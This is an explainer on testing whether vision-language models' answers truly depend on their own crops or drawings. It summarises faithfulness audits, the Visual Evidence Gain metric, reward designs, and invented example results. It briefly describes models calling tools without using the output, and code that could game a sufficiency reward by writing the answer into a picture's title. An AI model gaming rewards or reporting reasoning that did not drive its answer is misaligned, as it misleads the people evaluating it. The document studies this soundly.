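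The position of a marker can also be ambiguous. On SketchVLM's counting task, Collins and colleagues scored a marker as correct if it fell inside the bounding box of an object that had no other marker. Gemini 3 Pro placed 95.9% of its markers correctly, but GPT-5 placed only 51.0% correctly, even though 75.4% of its counts were right. GPT-5 is poor at estimating coordinates, so a marker beside a mug may mean that it counted the mug but drew the marker in the wrong place. A user who treats every misplaced marker as a counting error would reject some correct answers.

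A correct count can also hide mistakes. If the model had left out the hidden mug but put an eighth box on a bowl, its answer of "eight" would still have been right. A person would have needed to look at the boxes to find the two errors.

Whether the boxes produced the answer depends on what "produced" means. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) contrasts two possible standards. The first requires the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, while the second requires only that removing the explanation lowers the model's score. Boxes could meet the second standard by improving counts across a thousand photographs, even if the model ignored them on this shelf.

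A user who only wants the number of mugs can add the missing one to the count, but a builder who wants to prevent more mistakes has to find out why this one happened. The builder could, for example, draw the eighth box, return the corrected picture to the model and check whether its answer changes.

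## Testing whether the answer depends on the drawing

In an intervention test, the tester would give the model that counted seven mugs a corrected picture, called a counterfactual image, in place of its seven-box picture. The question, the photograph and everything the model wrote before the picture arrived would stay the same. If the model now answers "eight", and rarely does so when it receives the seven-box picture again, its answer depended on the picture. If it still answers "seven", it may have ignored the picture, or it may already have been certain of its count.

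The most detailed tests of this kind replace crops of photographs rather than drawings.

### An audit of six models

Wang and colleagues audited six open models that choose a region of an image, receive an enlarged copy and continue reasoning. The enlarged pixels can affect the answer by showing something useful. The request itself can also affect the answer, for example if writing "let's zoom in on the glove" makes the model more confident in a guess about the glove. The audit separates these effects at three levels of increasing precision.

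At the first level, Wang and colleagues compared each model with and without its cropping tool. On V\*, the tool added 6.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and none for DeepEyes. The largest gain was 21.3 points, for Mini-o3 on the VisualProbe benchmark. This comparison doesn't show whether a gain came from the cropped pixels or from the model's requests for them.

At the second level, they replaced every crop with one of the same shape from a random part of the same image, then let the model continue. They decided against replaying the original run with new crops because the model's later text would still contain information from the real crops.

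| Model | V\*, no tool | V\*, real crops | V\*, random crops | Change from real to random crops, five benchmarks | V\* runs that reached the 12-call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | −1.6 to +1.3 | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | −1.0 to +1.1 | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | −15.1 to −2.1 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | −48.2 to −14.7 | 50.3% |
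| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | −60.7 to −21.3 | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | −64.2 to −50.4 | 84.8% |

Thyme writes Python to make its crops, so it is the closest of the six to a code-drawn scratchpad. But it averaged only about 0.1 tool calls per question on V\*, so most of its runs had no crop to replace, and its result is weak evidence of how it uses crops. DeepEyes averaged one call per question, so its near-zero change is much stronger evidence.

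In the traces from one question about the material of a glove, the models responded differently to incorrect images. DeepEyes received random noise instead of a close-up and wrote that the glove was blue and smooth, without noting a problem. Qwen3-VL-8B received a black rectangle, treated it as a technical fault and answered from the original photograph. Mini-o3 received a crop of something else, noted that the glove was missing and requested another crop.

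Requests like Mini-o3's account for part of the large drops. Its average number of calls on V\* rose from 2.1 to 9.1, and a run that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test and made the models answer at the limit. Accuracy rose to 36.6% for Mini-o3, 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

All of these scores are still lower than the same models' scores without a tool. The wrong crops did more than remove the benefit of the right ones, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much real crops help. Mini-o3 lost 64.2 points with random crops, although real crops had added only 5.5.

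### Visual Evidence Gain

At the third level, Wang and colleagues tested one crop at a time. They stopped the run, added the marker that opens an answer, and read the probability of each multiple-choice option, rescaled so that the options add up to 1. The probability gap is

*g* = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option).

It runs from −1, when the model is certain of a wrong option, to 1, when it is certain of the right one. They measured *g* before the call, after the real crop and after a random crop. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the change that the real crop produces minus the change that the random crop produces:

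VEG = (*g*_real − *g*_before) − (*g*_random − *g*_before) = *g*_real − *g*_random.

The gap before the call cancels out, and the effect of the request also cancels out because the model's text is identical in both cases. The following numbers are invented to show the calculation.

| Moment | Correct option | Most likely wrong option | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
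| After the real crop | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| After a random crop | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The gap rises by 0.55 with the real crop and by 0.15 with the random one, so VEG is the difference, 0.40. A tester who measured only the real crop would attribute the full 0.55 to the pixels. In the actual audit, Wang and colleagues averaged each VEG value over three random crops.

| Model, on V\* | Average change, real crop | Average change, random crop | Average VEG | Calls with VEG within 0.01 of zero |
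|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

Cropping the image greatly raised DeepEyes's confidence in the right answer, but a random crop had 87% of the effect of the real one. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a random crop had almost no effect on average, so the gain from the real crop came from what it showed.

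VEG can also be near zero because the model was already confident before the call. If *g* is 0.96 at that point, a real crop can add at most 0.04. Wang and colleagues counted a model as confident when *g* was above 0.95. Qwen3-VL-8B was above this threshold before 64% of its calls, and the average VEG for those calls was about zero. The average for its other calls was 0.55.

They then sorted the V\* runs into four groups.

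| Model | Used the result well | Used the result but planned badly | Called without using the result | No tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 7.9% | 0.0% | 72.8% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24.1% | 4.2% | 58.6% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.9% | 3.1% | 70.7% | 5.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 45.0% | 9.9% | 34.6% | 10.5% |

A run counts as calling without using the result if the model was already sure before its first call, or if none of its crops had a VEG of at least 0.01. A run counts as badly planned if it continued after the model became sure, or if it reached the call limit.

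Wang and colleagues call the group that didn't use the result "Calling Without Looking", which is too strong for some of its members. If a real crop pushes the model towards a wrong answer, its VEG is negative, and the rule counts the run as not using the crop even if the crop had a large effect. This probably applies to many of Qwen3-VL-8B's mistakes, where VEG averaged −0.43 even for the best crop in each run. The share of Mini-o3's runs in the group also depends on the VEG cut-off, ranging from 29.8% to 45.0% in the settings Wang and colleagues tried, while the share for DeepEyes stayed between 72% and 74%.

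For Qwen3-VL-8B, the runs that used crops well, about a fifth of the total, added 7.6 points to accuracy. The other runs lowered it slightly, so the tool's net gain was 6.9 points.

Wang and colleagues tested only cropping and zooming, and they don't claim that other tools would show the same patterns. Their findings may not apply to drawings, because a crop can reveal details that were too small to make out, whereas a model that draws a line has already chosen where the line goes. Their third level also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

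### Changing the text and the crops separately

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared how much a model's written reasoning and its image crops influence its answer. In one test, they used GPT-4o to insert mistakes into the text and left the crops unchanged. In the other, they kept the text and replaced each crop with one from elsewhere in the image that barely overlapped the original. They tested DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and a model they had trained to make better crops.

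| Model, on V\* | Change after mistakes in the text | Change after wrong crops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 points | −1.0 points |
| Pixel Reasoner | −8.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Liu and colleagues' model | −17.8 points | −3.7 points |

The effects of wrong crops on DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner were small enough that they could be due to chance. The third model's drop was statistically significant (*p* = 0.016), and the published figures are consistent with seven answers changing from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. On the two HR-Bench tests, which use larger images, the third model's average drops were 0.6 and 1.7 points, neither of them significant.

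The two kinds of change aren't equally strong, so the results don't mean that text matters 13 times as much to DeepEyes as pictures do. A mistake in the text can state a wrong fact, but a crop of the wrong place may merely fail to help. The test also keeps the model's text, so if that text describes the real crop, the answer could stay the same even when the crop is changed. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the model write new text, and DeepEyes's results still hardly changed.

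Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, started with a simpler check of whether any of a run's crops contained the object in question. Using GPT-4o to judge the crops, they found such a crop for only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers on V\* and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's. They then trained their own model, CodeV, which writes Python to process images. It answered 84.8% of V\* questions correctly. On 68.0% of all questions, it both answered correctly and had a crop containing the right object, so about 80% of its correct answers came with such a crop.

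A model can still ignore a good crop, so Hou and colleagues also replaced all the returned images and recorded what changed. These are the results with random crops.

| Model | Reasoning text changed | Next tool action changed | Final answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Reasoner | 28.3% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| DeepEyes | 5.2% | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| CodeV | 82.7% | 44.5% | 8.9% |

Hou and colleagues' conclusion that CodeV "genuinely relies on tool outputs" fairly describes its reasoning text, but more than 90% of its final answers stayed the same when its crops were wrong. They found that in those cases CodeV often switched to reasoning in text or answered directly. The comparison has no reruns with the real crops, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

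### Rewards as a possible cause

Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning causes the problem when it rewards only the outcome. A correct answer then earns the same reward whether or not the model used its crop. They present this explanation as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require training runs that differ only in the reward. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem more to rewards for including a crop regardless of what it shows, and Hou and colleagues attribute it to both kinds of reward.

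The remedies reward useful pictures. Liu and colleagues use

*R* = *r*_accuracy + *r*_format + *α* *r*_sufficient *r*_small,

where *α* sets the weight of the last term. The value of *r*_sufficient is 1 if another model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The value of *r*_small is the average amount of image data in a group of attempts at the same question, divided by the amount in this attempt. An attempt that uses half the average gets 2, and one that uses four times the average gets 0.25. Without this part, the model learned to make very large crops, sometimes of the entire image.

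Hou and colleagues use

*R* = *λ*_accuracy *r*_accuracy + *λ*_tool *r*_tool,

where the two *λ* values are weights, with accuracy weighted more heavily. A judge model scores each tool result by whether it helps to answer the question, and *r*_tool is the average of these scores. The judge sees the question and the result but not the model's code or reasoning, so the model can't earn a higher score by describing a poor crop well.

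Both teams also tried other rewards from the same starting point. Liu and colleagues found that a bonus for using crops made the crops far less likely to contain enough information, while their own reward made them more likely to. This is evidence that rewards affect crop quality, but it doesn't measure whether the answers depended on the crops.

When Hou and colleagues rewarded their model only for accuracy, it gradually stopped using the tool and reasoned in text. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the hypothesis, that rewarding only accuracy leads a model to draw pictures and ignore them. A bonus for calling tools may be more responsible for ignored pictures, which is a reason to check systems that use one, such as V-Thinker.

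Anyone adapting these rewards to drawing has to keep the code from writing the answer in the picture's title, since that alone would make the picture "sufficient". Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between faithfulness and accuracy, so better pictures may not raise accuracy.

### A test with lines, boxes and labels

Of these tests, the one in *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has the setup closest to a code-drawn scratchpad. Its models write structured instructions rather than Python. An instruction might specify a line, a box or a label, with coordinates from 0 to 1,000, and a separate renderer adds it to the image. The model must specify exactly one change in its first step and can specify more later.

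The test set has 1,200 questions in 12 categories. To keep only questions that require looking at the image, Yan and colleagues discarded any that a model answered correctly from a written description in at least three of five attempts. They then compared four conditions, including one in which an image editor made a misleading but natural-looking change to the picture before the model received it.

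| Model | Reasoning in text | Instructions but no picture | Normal picture | Corrupted picture | Answers that differed between the two pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% | 52.0% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% | 54.2% |

Only o3 scored higher with a normal picture than with text reasoning, by three questions out of 1,200. But corrupting the picture lowered accuracy for all four models. As with Mini-o3's crops, pictures can influence a model's answers without improving them overall.

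Nearly all of this effect came from simple 3D scenes, where the models had to identify, compare or count objects. The four models' average accuracy on these scenes fell from 63.6% with normal pictures to 50.0% with corrupted ones. In one example, o3 counted two objects with the normal markers and five with the corrupted ones. The average fell by only 0.1 percentage points on diagrams and puzzles, and by 0.4 on real-world scenes.

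Drawing worked especially poorly for geometry. GPT-5.5 solved 81 of 100 problems with text reasoning, 46 with normal pictures and 55 with corrupted ones. The renderer may be partly responsible, since the normal pictures were often inaccurate. A judge model rated them about 0.6 out of 1 on average for how well they matched the instructions.

The judge also rated whether the model's reasoning appeared to use the returned picture. In the 3D scenes, corruption lowered accuracy by 15.5 points in runs with the top rating and 3.5 points in runs with the bottom rating. But for diagrams and puzzles, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points even in runs with the top rating. Reasoning that appears to use the picture is therefore not a reliable sign that the answer depended on it.

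The test has several weaknesses. When people checked 120 corrupted pictures, only 68 passed all five quality criteria. In those 68 cases, corruption lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, or six questions. The share of changed answers has no baseline from repeated runs with normal pictures, and many of these questions are hard enough that a model might change its answer anyway.

More importantly for drawing, the image editor could alter the original scene as well as the added marks. In one case, it removed the branding from a tie. The model also still had the original image and its own instructions, including the coordinates, so it could have ignored a corrupted line and used the coordinates instead. None of these four studies separates the effect of a drawn picture from the effect of the code that produced it.

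### Separating the picture from the code

Menon and colleagues found that GPT-4o had almost the same accuracy whether it was given the picture alone or the picture with its code. However, the code and picture matched, so the model could have used either one when it had both. To find out which it used, a tester has to give it a picture that conflicts with the code.

A two-by-two test can check whether the answer depends on the drawing. Its four conditions vary whether the model can see the code and whether the picture is true or altered. Suppose a question describes a route and asks which object is at the end, and a red dot marks that spot on the map. The dot is beside the lamp in the true map and beside the chair in the altered one. The tester saves the run once the map is ready, then requests an answer under each condition. When hiding the code, the tester also has to remove printed output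 and any earlier text that gives the coordinates or the answer.

These are invented results for 200 questions.

| Condition | Answer fits the true map | Answer fits the altered map | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code visible, true map | 164 | 4 | 32 |
| Code visible, altered map | 148 | 20 | 32 |
| Code hidden, true map | 160 | 5 | 35 |
| Code hidden, altered map | 62 | 104 | 34 |

With the code hidden, altering the map adds 99 answers that fit the altered map, or 49.5 percentage points. With the code visible, it adds only 16, or 8 points. The imaginary model can read a map, but it rarely follows the altered one when it also has the code. Accuracy with the true map is almost the same whether the code is hidden or visible (82% and 80%), so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

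Even with this result, the model may be looking at both the map and the code, finding that they disagree and trusting the code. In a fifth condition, the tester can change the coordinates in the code to match the altered map. If most answers are now "chair", the model was using the map, the code or both. If most are still "lamp", it was probably working from the description of the route in the question.

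If altering the map instead had a large effect in both rows, the model would be relying on the picture even when the code was available. If it had little effect in either row, the model would probably be getting its answers elsewhere or failing to detect the change.

With an open model, the tester can measure the probability gap instead of counting answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that altering the map lowers *g* from 0.80 to −0.40 when the code is hidden, but only from 0.85 to 0.70 when the code is visible. The drawn equivalent of VEG is then 1.20 without the code and 0.15 with it. For a commercial model, the tester can request each answer 20 times and compare how often it changes. Repetition is especially important when testing whether one particular answer depended on its picture, since a single change could be chance.

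### Choosing the alteration

The safest way to alter a drawing is to edit its code and run it again. This keeps the style and changes only the intended part, which image editors often fail to do. If the drawing is on a photograph, the photograph should stay the same.

The altered picture should lead to a different, definite answer. Moving the red dot from the lamp to the chair does this, and so does adding an eighth box to the mugs. An auxiliary line is harder to test. If the line through C in the triangle example is redrawn so that it isn't parallel to AB, the figure doesn't support a particular wrong answer, so the tester can only record whether the model's answer or argument changes.

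The change also has to be large enough to see but not so strange that the model ignores it. A blank image is usually too strange. On V\*, blank images lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 29.3 points, compared with 60.7 for random crops, probably because the model treated many of the blank images as faults. A person who hasn't seen the original should check that the altered picture gives the intended answer.

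One control is to return the true picture again, which shows how often the answer changes when the picture is unaltered. Another is to return it with a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as thicker lines, and see whether the answer changes anyway. If thicker lines change as many answers as moving the dot, the test hasn't shown that the model uses the dot's position.

### When the answer doesn't change

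A result of no change has several possible explanations, most of which the tester can check.

| Possible reason | Check |
|---|---|
| The model was already sure | Request the answer several times before returning any picture |
| It used the code or printed output | Hide them |
| It used the question or the original image | Leave out the drawing and code and see whether it gives the same answer |
| It noticed the alteration and rejected it | Read the new trace and try a less obvious alteration |
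| It couldn't see the alteration | Ask a narrow question about the altered part |

If none of these explains the result, the model probably ignored the picture.

The first check is worth doing for every question. If the model answers "lamp" 19 times out of 20 before it receives the map, a true map can hardly make it more certain. An altered map could still have a large effect, because it supports a different answer. If the model keeps answering "lamp" despite the altered map, it didn't need the map for this question, but it might depend on one for a harder route. It may also be right to trust its earlier reasoning over a picture that contradicts it.

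The tester should report results separately for questions the model was sure about before drawing and questions it was unsure about. Testing only the unsure ones gives the clearest evidence of whether the model can use a drawing, but it exaggerates how often drawings matter in ordinary use. If the model's answers before drawing are nearly always right when it is sure, a builder can skip the drawing on similar questions and save computation, much as Wang and colleagues suggest for unnecessary crops.
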